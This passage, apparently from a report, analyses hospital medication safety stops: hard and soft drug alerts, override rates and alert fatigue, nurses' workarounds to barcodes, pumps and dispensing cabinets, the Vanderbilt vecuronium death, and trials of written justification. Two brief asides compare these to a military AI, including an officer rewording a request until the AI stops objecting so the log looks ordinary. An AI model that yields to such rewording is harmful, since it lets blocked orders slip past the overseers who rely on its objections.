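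The count of desired responses was also flawed because it did not depend on whether the patient needed the drug. If a doctor met the block, gave up and left a patient without warfarin for three days, that counted as a success. The 57.2 per cent probably includes at least some of the four delays. The measure may also have counted some appropriate responses as failures. According to the alert window, clinicians could order warfarin if they stopped the antibiotic. Anyone who did so and then re-entered the warfarin order within ten minutes would count as a failure under the published definition. HealthExec reports that warfarin was the reordered drug in 78 of the 83 undesired responses, so this could matter a good deal if clinicians had to re-enter the order themselves.

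Strom and Schinnar also give no count of delays in the control group. A pharmacist's phone call can also lead a hesitant doctor to cancel a necessary drug, though presumably less often.

Neither trial compared a soft stop with a hard stop on the same pair of drugs. The difference between 25 per cent and 57 per cent cannot be taken as the effect of blocking, because doctors may take the antibiotic interaction more seriously and the control groups had different safeguards. Together, the trials make it likely that blocking changes behaviour more than asking for a reason does, but the size of the difference cannot be estimated from them.

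### Hard and soft stops at other hospitals

A 2018 review by Powers and colleagues gathered 32 studies of hard stops, four of which compared them directly with soft stops. Hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for restraining a patient, both kinds of alert led to more renewals than no alert, with no difference between the two. This evidence for hard stops is limited. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, a news article that quotes the review at length, only one of the four comparisons looked at the delivery of care, measuring money saved by preventing duplicate laboratory tests, and none compared how often patients came to harm.

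Duplicate tests are a good place to use a hard stop because wrongly blocking one does little harm. If the software refuses a second blood test that the doctor needed, the patient usually waits a little and the doctor makes a call. Wrongly blocking a warfarin order can leave the patient without protection against a stroke for three days. A result from duplicate tests is therefore weak support for a hard stop on warfarin orders.

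In three of the review's ten studies with data on users' experience, clinicians accepted the hard stops poorly and found ways around them. In one of the studies with better acceptance, researchers attributed it partly to how rarely the hard stop appeared.

More studies have looked at drug alerts in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, published in 2025, covers 69 of them, and 58 reported better prescribing. Of the 56 studies that compared periods before and after an alert or followed a trend over time, 50 found a benefit, compared with 8 of the 13 randomised trials, which are a stronger design. In a before-and-after study, an improvement that was already under way can be mistaken for an effect of the alert, and only 12 of the 56 studies allowed for seasonal changes. Hospitals are also more likely to publish results for alerts that worked.

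The type of alert mattered too. Alerts that used a patient's laboratory results showed a benefit in 9 of 11 studies, and dose-size checks did in 6 of 7. Alerts about interactions between two drugs, the kind that Strom's group tested, showed a benefit in only 5 of 10. A likely reason is that laboratory and dose alerts use information specific to the patient, while an interaction alert fires whenever both drugs are on the patient's medication list.

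Few of the studies measured what happened to patients. The review's abstract reports a benefit in 7 of the 10 that did, while its text reports one in 7 of 11. The benefits included fewer falls, less kidney damage and shorter stays in intensive care. The review lists Penn's antibiotic trial among the studies without a benefit, along with one in which surgical wound infections rose after an alert had shortened preventive courses of antibiotics, though the rise stayed within limits the surgeons considered acceptable. In both cases, the alert reduced one risk by increasing another that was not its designers' main concern.

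The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reached a similar judgement in *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*. It rated the evidence that drug alerts reduce errors as moderate and the evidence that they prevent injuries from drugs as low. Most studies measure either the benefits or the harms of alerts, and they take place in different hospitals with different software, so reviewers can't simply subtract the harms from the benefits. Penn's antibiotic trial is valuable partly because it looked for both in the same patients, although it did not count bleeds.

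### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

An older, much-quoted estimate, repeated in the 2025 review, is that clinicians override 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. A newer study, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals and found that clinicians overrode 95 per cent of them. For 37.7 per cent, the record contained no reason for the override. Doctors there received 323 alerts for every 100 medicines they ordered for patients on the wards.

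An override is a mistake only if the alert was right, so these rates alone don't show how many overrides were mistakes. Checking that requires reading the patients' records, which researchers have done for small samples.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, and doctors accepted 40 per cent of the 24,849 that remained. The researchers checked eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. They judged 338 of the 496, or 68.2 per cent, appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks including sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to certain combinations of drugs.

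*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found a far lower proportion of relevant alerts in an emergency department. Reviewers read 382 cases and found that only 28 of the alerts, or 7.3 per cent, were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen the 20 medicines whose alerts doctors overrode most, expecting those alerts to be poor, so the figure understates the proportion of relevant alerts across the department.

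Both samples help to show what would happen if a hospital turned such alerts into absolute blocks. It would stop the wrong overrides and the right ones alike. Let w be the share of overrides that are wrong, H the average harm from a wrong override, and D the average harm from blocking an order that was right. Then the block reduces total harm only if:

w × H > (1 − w) × D

In the Harvard sample, w, the share of overrides that were wrong, was 0.318, so a wrong override would have to do more than 2.1 times as much harm as a wrongful block to justify blocking. If only 7.3 per cent of overrides were wrong, the ratio would have to be nearly 13. Even that is conceivable, because a missed interaction can kill, while a blocked order may require only a phone call to resolve. But the call helps only if the doctor makes it and somebody answers. The Penn trial shows how D, the harm from a wrongful block,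 can grow when the doctor gives up.

A serious problem with one type of alert can also go unnoticed in override rates. At the Saudi hospitals, reviewers most often judged overrides to be wrong when the alert concerned a drug allergy. Those mistakes can lead to anything from hives to a fatal reaction, but they hardly affect the total among 4.4 million alerts.

### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, which doctors develop when most of the alerts they see are irrelevant. TechTarget's article, drawing on Powers and colleagues, reports that clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95 per cent of alerts and may spend up to an hour a day sorting through notifications.

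Most alerts can be irrelevant even when the software is fairly accurate, because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose that 10 orders in every 1,000 are dangerous, and that the software catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags a tenth of the 990 safe ones. It then issues 9 right alerts and 99 wrong ones:

9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8 per cent

These invented figures produce alerts on about 11 per cent of orders, and 8 per cent of those alerts are right. The emergency department had alerts on 10.5 per cent of its orders, and reviewers found 7.3 per cent of the alerts they sampled relevant. A doctor there who dismissed every sampled alert without reading it would have been right more than nine times in ten. Dismissing any one alert this way is sensible, but the habit is dangerous over a year because the relevant alerts it misses add up. Software that checked military orders for illegality would have the same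 problem, since flagrantly illegal orders are presumably a small fraction of all orders.

Researchers mention alert fatigue much more often than they measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 earlier systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition, which was the number of alerts. Three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate, including *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020).

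Ray and colleagues argue that a high override rate does not by itself show fatigue, because tired users should dismiss every type of alert at about the same rate. In one study they describe, interaction alerts had the highest rate of wrong overrides but not the highest rate of overrides. The doctors were choosing badly which alerts to override, perhaps because the display did not make clear how severe an interaction could be. A hospital should show fewer alerts if its doctors are tired. If they misjudge one type of alert, removing alerts will not help and may hide a real danger, but a clearer display might work.

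Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated the measure, but it does separate fatigue from a doctor's settled and correct view that an alert is useless.

The decline in Penn's antibiotic trial resembles such a fall, but the trial recorded desired responses, which are not the same as appropriate ones. The hard stop itself is very unlikely to have caused fatigue, since the 55 clinicians who encountered it saw an average of between three and four alerts each in six months. They may have learned the quickest way past it, heard from colleagues that the pharmacy would usually agree, or already been in the habit of dismissing other alerts in the same software. The published results are consistent with any of these explanations.

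### Removing alerts and sorting them by severity

Doctors may dismiss alerts because most are irrelevant, but removing the irrelevant ones helps only modestly. One American hospital switched off its interaction alerts of intermediate severity and compared several months before the change with several months after. Doctors accepted the alerts on 7.4 per cent of the orders that still produced any, up from about 5.3 per cent. This was a relative rise of 40 per cent, but they still overrode more than nine in ten. The number of orders whose only alert was an interaction alert fell by 69 per cent, while acceptance of those alerts rose only from about 2 to 4 per cent.

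There are two plausible reasons for so small a gain. The remaining alerts may still have been mostly irrelevant, because an alert can warn of a severe reaction that the patient has almost no chance of having. Or the doctors may have developed a habit of dismissing alerts over years, and a few months of better alerts did not break it. The second explanation would be worse for designers, because it would mean that a system that starts out with too many alerts may not regain its users' attention by improving.

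The evidence is more encouraging where alerts were chosen carefully. Doctors in the Harvard practices, which had screened their interaction alerts, accepted 40 per cent of them, compared with 5 per cent at the Saudi hospitals. The settings differ in too many ways for screening to explain the whole gap, but AHRQ also found moderate evidence that improved or better targeted alerts reduce errors and injuries. In a 2024 randomised trial by Bakker and colleagues, included in the 2025 review, interaction alerts tailored to intensive care reduced the use of high-risk combinations and shortened patients' stays. It was one of only two randomised trials in the review that clearly hid the next group assignment from the people enrolling participants.

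Hospitals can also keep minor alerts but make them less intrusive. Powers and colleagues add passive alerts as a third level, below soft and hard stops. A hospital that uses these levels shows the least serious alerts in the margin and blocks orders only for the few most serious. Because blocks are then rare, doctors have less reason to assume they are unimportant. But sorting the alerts takes expert time. One team needed about four months to grade warnings about drugs unsuitable for patients with particular conditions, and somebody has to repeat the work as drugs and evidence change.

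Severity alone is also not enough to decide which alerts should block an order. Strom's group chose the interaction between warfarin and an antibiotic because it was among the few that clearly matter, so it would rank in the top level on any severity scale. The stop still delayed treatment for four patients in six months, because some people urgently need one or both of the drugs. A hospital deciding whether to block a combination therefore also needs to know how often a good doctor would have reason to order it anyway. If the answer is almost never, the stop can be hard. About 300 patients a year at Penn received both warfarin and this antibiotic, and the hospitals did not know how many of them should have.

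## How clinicians work around medication safety stops

Hospitals also put stops between the approved order and the patient. Nurses scan barcodes before giving a drug, program pumps with dose limits, and take medicines from locked cabinets. Each stop can delay a dose that the patient needs, and nurses have found ways around all of them.

### Barcodes at the bedside

A barcode system checks that the nurse is giving the right drug to the right patient. The nurse scans the drug's label and the patient's wristband, and the computer looks for a matching order. If the drug, dose, time or patient is wrong, the computer alerts the nurse, who can correct the mistake or override the alert and enter a reason. The nurse can also override when a barcode won't scan. The stop is therefore soft, and the computer logs every override.

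Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how nurses used barcode systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on hospital meetings and helped one hospital list the ways its process could fail. They also analysed a month of override records covering about 308,000 doses. They needed several methods because staff often conceal workarounds. The nurses knew the researchers were watching, so they probably followed the rules more closely than usual.

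The team found 15 types of workaround, which they sorted into three groups.

| Group | Types | Examples | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped steps | 7 | Giving a drug without scanning it; a second nurse confirming a high-risk drug without looking at it | Wrong drug, dose or patient |
| Steps out of order | 1 | Recording a dose before the patient has swallowed it | The patient misses a dose that the record shows as given |
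| Unauthorised steps | 7 | Scanning a copy of a wristband taped to a doorjamb; scanning one tablet packet several times; muting the alarm | A drug for one patient goes to another, or a different tablet goes unnoticed |

They also identified 31 probable causes, most of them mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and computer carts didn't fit through doors. Some drugs arrived with the barcode covered by a label reminding nurses to scan it. Most workarounds had several causes, and giving a drug without scanning it had 19.

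Nurses overrode the system for 10.3 per cent of doses and 4.2 per cent of patient checks. In 77 per cent of the drug overrides, they reported that the barcode would not scan, without saying what was wrong. In another 16 per cent, the barcode was missing or unreadable. So nurses usually overrode the system because it could not check the drug, and seldom because they disagreed with the result of a check. However, "won't scan" is an easy reason to give, and the records don't show how often it was true.

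The system still caught mistakes. Over a later year, 23,828 alerts at four of the hospitals, about 16 a day at each, apparently led nurses to switch to a different drug or patient. If the month of override records was typical, nurses overrode the system about 19 times for each of these corrections. Koppel and colleagues' study is good evidence that workarounds are common and varied, but it did not measure errors or harm, so it doesn't show how many patients the workarounds hurt.

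Later work suggests that the problems have persisted. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who found a smudged label during a hospital's first barcode rollout and copied a fresh one from the ordering system. It also cites a 2021 observational study that found that barcode problems were still widespread. A 2025 review of interviews and observations, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, again lists obstacles including labels that don't work, inflexible software and interruptions.

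### Infusion pumps and the drug library

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate the nurse sets. A "smart" pump also has a library of the drugs, concentrations and doses the hospital allows. If the nurse selects a drug from the library and enters a dose beyond a soft limit, the pump displays a warning that she can dismiss. Beyond a hard limit, she has to change the dose, stop the infusion or leave the library. Outside the library, in basic mode, she programs the pump by hand and it applies no dose limits. Unlike an Airbus pilot, a nurse can choose to bypass the limits on a machine that is working normally.

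*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions recorded at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff used the pumps' drug library for 95.9 per cent of infusions on average, but for only 73.2 per cent in the dataset with the lowest rate. They ran 542,051 infusions in basic mode, without the library. When they used the library, they overrode 92.9 per cent of soft-limit alerts, which is similar to the override rates for drug-ordering alerts.

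In the study, hard limits accounted for 68 per cent of "good catches", meaning alerts after which staff reprogrammed the pump. This is weaker evidence for hard limits than it appears, because the formula counts every attempt to exceed one as a good catch. That would apparently include a case in which a nurse hit the limit, switched to basic mode and gave the same dose. The figures also do not show whether the original doses were dangerous.

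Hard limits can't account for all the use of basic mode. Staff ran into them 289,650 times, and even if a nurse had switched to basic mode every time, nearly half of the basic-mode infusions would need another explanation. Hospitals where staff hit hard limits more often used the library about as much as the others. The researchers all work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and their data came from a single type of pump.

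Gaps in the library are another explanation. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* describes a newborn unit where nurses ran 11 to 16 per cent of infusions in basic mode. The nurses told the researchers that the library lacked many of the fluids they used. A nurse who needs one of those fluids may use basic mode because she has no other way to treat the baby with that pump.

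*The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) describes a hospital programme that showed pharmacists and nurses, in real time, which infusions were running outside the drug library. With this reporting, library use reached 100 per cent in all six intensive care units, while other departments bypassed the library 34 per cent of the time. The hospital also loosened limits that staff had found too strict. Intensive care differs from other departments, so the reporting may not explain the whole gap.

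Newer systems send the doctor's order directly to the pump, so the nurse has fewer numbers to type. A 2026 review of intensive care, *Beyond Human Error*, cites a study in which this reduced administration errors by 15.4 to 54.8 per cent. But the review warns that staff may bypass the connection if it is slower than programming the pump by hand.

### The death at Vanderbilt

An automated dispensing cabinet is a computerised drug cupboard on a ward. Normally, a pharmacist reviews an order before the nurse takes out the drug. An override lets the nurse take out a much larger range of drugs without that review, because a patient who has stopped breathing cannot wait for a pharmacist.

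On 26 December 2017 Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was waiting for a scan. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered the sedative Versed. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to fetch it from the neurological intensive care unit. According to a case summary by the University of Florida Self-Insurance Program (2022), Vaught was experienced and was covering wherever the unit needed her while training a new colleague.

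KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that Vaught searched the cabinet for Versed by typing "VE", not realising that she needed the drug's generic name, midazolam. When Versed did not appear, she used the override and typed "VE" again. This time the search brought up vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

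Federal inspectors later reconstructed the rest from hospital records and interviews. The pharmacy had approved the sedative, Versed, at 2:49 p.m., ten minutes before Vaught took out the vecuronium, so the drug she wanted was available under Murphey's name. The cabinet displayed a warning that overrides were for urgent orders, and the vial's cap warned of a paralysing agent. Unlike Versed, vecuronium comes as a powder that must be mixed with liquid. Vaught read the mixing instructions but did not check the name again. The radiology department did not yet have barcode scanning, which could have caught the mismatch. She gave the injection and left without monitoring Murphey. Staff called the resuscitation team half an hour after Vaught took out the vial, and Murphey died early the next morning.

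### How routine the overrides were

Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses overrode the cabinets every day and that "you couldn't get a bag of fluids" without an override. She blamed delays caused by a new records system and said the hospital had told nurses to avoid them by using overrides. *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports her claim that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days.

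She had an interest in making overrides look normal, but other witnesses partly supported her. A former Vanderbilt nurse, called by the prosecution, testified that all the hospital's nurses had delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to overcome them. Advisory Board (2022) reports that a nurse educator from the same unit also called overrides common. KFF Health News noted that Vanderbilt had never confirmed or denied this.

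The sedative order had already reached the cabinet, so those delays did not cause the drug's absence from the screen, but they may have made it look like the usual fault. If drugs had seldom failed to appear on the ward, a nurse would have had more reason to check what she had typed. Nurses probably also paid much less attention to the warning about urgent orders if they saw it every time they needed ordinary fluids.

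### Prosecution and repairs

Prosecutors argued that Vaught had "multiple chances" to pay attention, and they based a charge of reckless homicide partly on the override. In March 2022 the jury acquitted her of that charge but, as Patient Safety Solutions reports, convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation, after which the court would expunge the conviction, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*.

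Vanderbilt itself received no punishment. A state investigator testified that the health department believed the hospital bore "a heavy burden of responsibility". The hospital had not reported the error to regulators, although the law required it, and they learned of it from an anonymous tip. The death certificate gave a natural cause. The patient-safety organisation ECRI argues in *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* that prosecuting nurses leads staff to hide their mistakes. This concern is reasonable because hospitals depend on staff to report the faults that lead to workarounds. Still, it is hard to excuse giving an injection without reading the name on the vial, however many overrides the ward required.

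The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a record of the federal inspection, reports that Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from the override list on 1 March 2018 but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug. The hospital judged that delaying access to rocuronium in an emergency would endanger patients more than leaving it on the list.

The other changes came only after the inspectors' visit, which had put the hospital's Medicare payments at risk. From 27 November 2018, nurses had to type "PARA" to get any paralysing drug through an override. The cabinets displayed a stronger warning that the patient must be on a ventilator, and the hospital began checking monthly that a second person was verifying these drugs. NewsChannel 5's *Vandy patient dies after nurse gives lethal dose of wrong drug* reports that the federal agency accepted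 the plan and let the payments continue.

The new search term is a good fix because a nurse looking for a sedative is very unlikely to type "PARA", while a team that needs a paralysing drug in an emergency can type it quickly. EBSCO reports that another hospital group, Hackensack Meridian Health, made a broader change by raising the number of letters needed for an override search from one to five. Five letters of "Versed" would not have brought up vecuronium, but every urgent search now takes a little longer.

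### Why staff leave the intended route

Nurses are as exposed to alert fatigue as doctors. In Souza and colleagues' study, infusion pumps produced about one alert for every three infusions programmed from the drug library. Barcode scanners stopped nurses mainly when the scanner couldn't read a label. This can happen with the right drug as easily as with the wrong one, so a nurse can't tell from the stop whether she has made a mistake.

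Often the software also lacks an entry for something the nurse legitimately needs. The patient's own tablets from home may have no barcode, the pump library may omit a fluid, and a cabinet may list a sedative only under its generic name. In each case the order can be correct, but the nurse cannot confirm it in the software.

Clinicians find delays harder to accept when treatment is urgent. Some of the nurses whom Koppel and colleagues studied felt that an emergency took precedence over scanning. Hospitals partly agree, since they put paralysing drugs on the override list so that nurses can get them without waiting for the pharmacy. But nurses can also use the override when there is no emergency, and once they find it faster than waiting, they will use it for drugs that are not urgent.

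Koppel and colleagues recommend that, with rare exceptions, "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it". They doubt that repeating or adding rules will reduce workarounds. A hospital can make policy easier to follow by fixing scanners and filling gaps in drug libraries, or it can make workarounds harder. If it only made workarounds harder, nurses would have the same faulty equipment and fewer ways to treat the patient.

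### Why a workaround is usually worse than an override

Suppose a nurse can't scan a sleeping patient's wristband. If she overrides the check, the computer records the drug, the patient and her reason. If she instead scans a copy of the wristband taped to the doorjamb, the computer falsely records that she identified the patient at the bedside. The record looks like compliance, so nobody has reason to investigate.

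Override records also help hospitals find faults. Koppel and colleagues analysed one month of records, which contained 1,909 overrides caused by dead batteries, broken scanners and similar failures. One hospital group eventually replaced the batteries in all its machines. If the nurses had used copied barcodes to get past those failures, the failures would not have appeared in the records.

A workaround also tends to disable more than the check that prompted it. Overriding a soft limit on a pump permits one dose, which the pump has just warned the nurse about. Bypassing the pump's drug library removes every dose limit for that infusion, so if she later types 100 instead of 10, the pump will not warn her. Similarly, a copied wristband defeats the identity check for every drug that any nurse scans with it, including a drug meant for another patient.

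The distinction is less clear in practice. Basic mode is a legitimate feature, and Souza and colleagues could count how often staff used it but could not tell why. Vaught used an override rather than a workaround, and the cabinet logged it, but logging it did not protect Murphey in the half hour that mattered. If Murphey's nurses did make 20 overrides in three days, the records contained a warning that the hospital could act on only if somebody was reading them.

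A military AI could have both problems. If an officer reworded a request until the AI stopped objecting, the log would show what seemed to be an ordinary order. Openly overruling the objection would leave a record of the dispute, but that record couldn't prevent anything unless someone looked at it before the strike.

### The case for workarounds

Many researchers see workarounds as evidence about a system's design rather than as misconduct. Koppel and colleagues found none that were malicious and write that a workaround may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous. A nurse may skip a scan to avoid waking a sick patient, or to give an urgent drug while the scanner is broken. A Dutch study, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, defines workarounds neutrally as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions". In *I know I shouldn't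 but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) present them as an inevitable tension in trying to be a "good nurse". *Beyond Human Error* calls bypassing safety software a predictable response to flaws in the system.

This reading is largely right about the causes. It makes little sense to blame thousands of nurses individually for not scanning labels that can't be scanned. The reading is also right that obeying a stop can leave patients untreated, as happened in Penn's antibiotic trial.

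But a workaround with a good motive can still kill someone, and the nurse who benefits from it may not see the risk. The copied wristband saves her a little time on every round, while the one time she gives a drug to the wrong patient may come years later. Safety depends mostly on whether she replaces the check she has removed. A nurse who can't scan a wristband can still read the name on it and compare it with the order. Koppel and colleagues found that some nurses had stopped making such visual checks because they trusted the scanner, so bypassing it left them with no check.

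## Requiring a written reason or a second person

Designers who want an override to require thought as well as effort usually ask for a written reason or a second person's agreement. Hospitals have used both for years, and researchers have measured how each works in practice.

### A justification in the patient's record

Antibiotics do nothing for influenza, for most acute bronchitis or for ordinary colds, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested three ways of discouraging this. They randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to use none, one, two or all three for 18 months:

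- **Accountable justification.** When a clinician ordered an antibiotic, the software asked for a reason in the clinician's own words and put it in the patient's record. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record stated that there was no justification.
- **Suggested alternatives.** The software offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Peer comparison.** A monthly email told each clinician whether he was a "top performer", meaning one of those who least often prescribed antibiotics wrongly.

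Every clinician, including those in the control group, also took a course on the prescribing guidelines. The table gives the share of visits at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic for one of these illnesses. The last column comes from a follow-up that used its own statistical model, so its starting figures differ slightly from those at month 18.

| Group | Start | Month 18 | Extra fall compared with controls, in percentage points (95% interval) | Year after the trial ended |
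|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – | 14.2% to 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) | 6.1% to 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (-0.1 to 7.8) | 7.4% to 8.8% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) | 4.8% to 6.3% |

The justification group's rate fell by 18 points, but the control group's fell by 11 without any prompt, so the requirement to write a reason accounts for only about 7 points. That is still a large effect, because the justification group would have finished at about 12 per cent rather than 5 if its rate had fallen only as much as the control group's. The USC Schaeffer Center's press release *Without a 'Nudge;' Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard* presents the full 18 points as the effect compared with the control group.

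The control group probably improved because of the course, the knowledge that researchers were watching, and a general decline in antibiotic use. An earlier pilot of the same three methods, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows how large such effects can be. Prescribing for these illnesses fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent within a year, but the researchers found no significant link between the fall and any of the methods. Without a control group, the main trial would have made the prompt look more than twice as effective as it was.

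The trial also depended on the diagnosis the clinician entered. A clinician could have avoided the prompt by recording a bacterial infection instead of bronchitis, a workaround like those used with hospital barcodes. The clinicians were volunteers, so they may have been more willing than most to change their habits.

### What happened when the prompts stopped

*Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) followed the practices for another 12 months and 7,489 visits after the prompts and emails ended. The justification group started that year 8.1 points below the controls and finished it 1.6 points below. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) gives the adjusted loss relative to the controls as 6.5 points (95 per cent interval 4.2 to 8.8).

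Only the peer comparison group was still significantly better than the controls. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, the researchers suggested that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. Writing justifications for 18 months did not give most of these clinicians a lasting habit. The requirement worked while it was in force, so an organisation that adopts it should plan to keep it.

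### Other trials of written justification

Later trials have produced mixed results. In *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing*, Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea on opioid painkillers at 48 American practices. The trial included 22,616 patients who had new muscle, joint or back pain or a headache and had not taken opioids in the past year. All the clinicians saw an alert with the guidelines. Half of the practices also required a written justification, and half sent emails comparing clinicians with one another, so a quarter did both.

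The justification requirement had no clear effect on opioid prescribing. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.74 (95 per cent interval 0.46 to 1.18), so the requirement could have done anything from roughly halving the odds of a prescription to raising them slightly. The odds ratio for the comparison emails was lower, at 0.60 (0.38 to 0.96), but the gap had already appeared before anyone sent an email. Clinicians may have been anticipating the emails, or the practices may have differed from the start.

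The weaker result has two good explanations. The researchers had expected clinicians to prescribe opioids at 15 to 20 per cent of these visits, but the rate was only 4.2 per cent even in the control group. Clinicians had probably already stopped writing most of the easily avoidable prescriptions. The health systems' software committees had also asked the researchers not to flag blank justifications in the record, so a clinician could ignore the request for a justification without anyone noticing.

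Across all the groups in the trial, clinicians who saw the alert went ahead with the opioid in 394 of 447 cases, or 88 per cent. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had already considered the alternatives and decided before they typed the order. If so, a justification requirement has most of its effect before the prompt appears, by discouraging clinicians who know it is coming from placing the order at all.

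A third trial told clinicians explicitly what would happen if they gave no reason for a test. *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (2024) covered 60 practices over 18 months. One alert concerned PSA tests, which screen for prostate cancer and can lead older men into harmful procedures. It warned that without a justification, "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record", as quoted in HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests*. Unnecessary PSA tests fell by a reported 9 per cent and unnecessary urine tests by nearly 6 per cent. The alerts also described the harm a test could do, so these reductions can't be attributed to the written reason alone. A year after the alerts stopped, the improvement in urine testing had lasted but the improvement in PSA testing had not, according to HealthDay's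 *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025).

Reviews support the same conclusion, though less precisely. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, found 28 studies of alerts meant to reduce low-value care. Of these, 12 reported a benefit, 5 reported mixed results, 5 reported no effect, and 6 had no statistical test or no figures. Most of the alerts did not require a justification. A 2026 review of trials in children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, found that methods based on accountability and feedback reduced wrong prescribing more consistently than software alone. However, the review groups accountability with feedback, and feedback such as peer comparison may be responsible for much of the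 difference.

### Reasons entered to dismiss drug alerts

Most written reasons in hospitals are unlike those in the antibiotic trial. At the two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode nearly every alert, the software prompted them to choose a reason from a menu and then let them add free text. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counts what doctors entered for 4.2 million overrides. For more than a third, they chose the menu entry stating that they had selected no reason. For another 43.3 per cent, they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a doctor had overridden the alert. They added free text 13,461 times, and about two-thirds of those entries were nonsense, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

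Reasons for an override that look better are not always more informative. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* checked 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in Harvard-affiliated practices and found that the most common reason, at 43.9 per cent, was "will monitor as recommended". Clinicians chose "other" for 98 overrides but gave an explanation for only 18 of them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* analysed records of 6,551 overrides at another hospital. Doctors there promised to monitor the patient in 33 per cent of cases, selected no reason in 13 per cent and wrote their own explanation in 0.6 per cent. Poly and colleagues found the same few stock answers across 23 studies.

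A promise to monitor a patient may be sincere, but the software accepts it whether or not anyone later orders the blood test. To find out how often these promises are broken, a hospital would have to compare each one with the patient's later care.

A doctor who enters a worthless reason may still have made the right decision. Two pharmacists checked 307 of the Saudi overrides against the patients' records and judged 79 per cent of them appropriate. Many of those doctors presumably had a good reason and saw no point in writing it down yet again. As a result, an auditor can't use the written reasons to separate the good overrides from the dangerous ones.

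When people do give real reasons, designers can learn a lot from them. A New York health system tested alerts that suggested reducing diabetes medicines for older patients, and found no effect on prescribing. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, read the optional comments to find out why. Clinicians had commented on only 764 of 66,634 alerts. In 308 of those comments they disagreed with the guideline, and in 203 they complained that the alert had come at the wrong moment or gone to the wrong person. These clinicians were not typical, since nearly 99 per cent of alerts drew no comment. Still, the designers could not have learned from an override rate alone that some clinicians thought the advice was wrong.

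### Why the same request gets different answers

The most obvious difference is how often the request appears. Meeker and colleagues counted about four visits a month for each clinician, and the prompt appeared only if the clinician ordered an antibiotic. Doctors on the Saudi wards got more than three alerts for every drug they ordered, too many to answer each with a thoughtful explanation and still treat patients.

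Showing an alert rarely is not enough to make it work. In Penn's trial of warfarin and painkillers, clinicians seldom saw the alert that prompted them for a reason, yet it worked no better than a passive one. The antibiotic prompt differed in that a colleague who opened the record would see the justification, or see that there was none, under the clinician's name. Reasons for dismissing drug alerts usually go into a log that no colleague reads, and doctors seem to know this.

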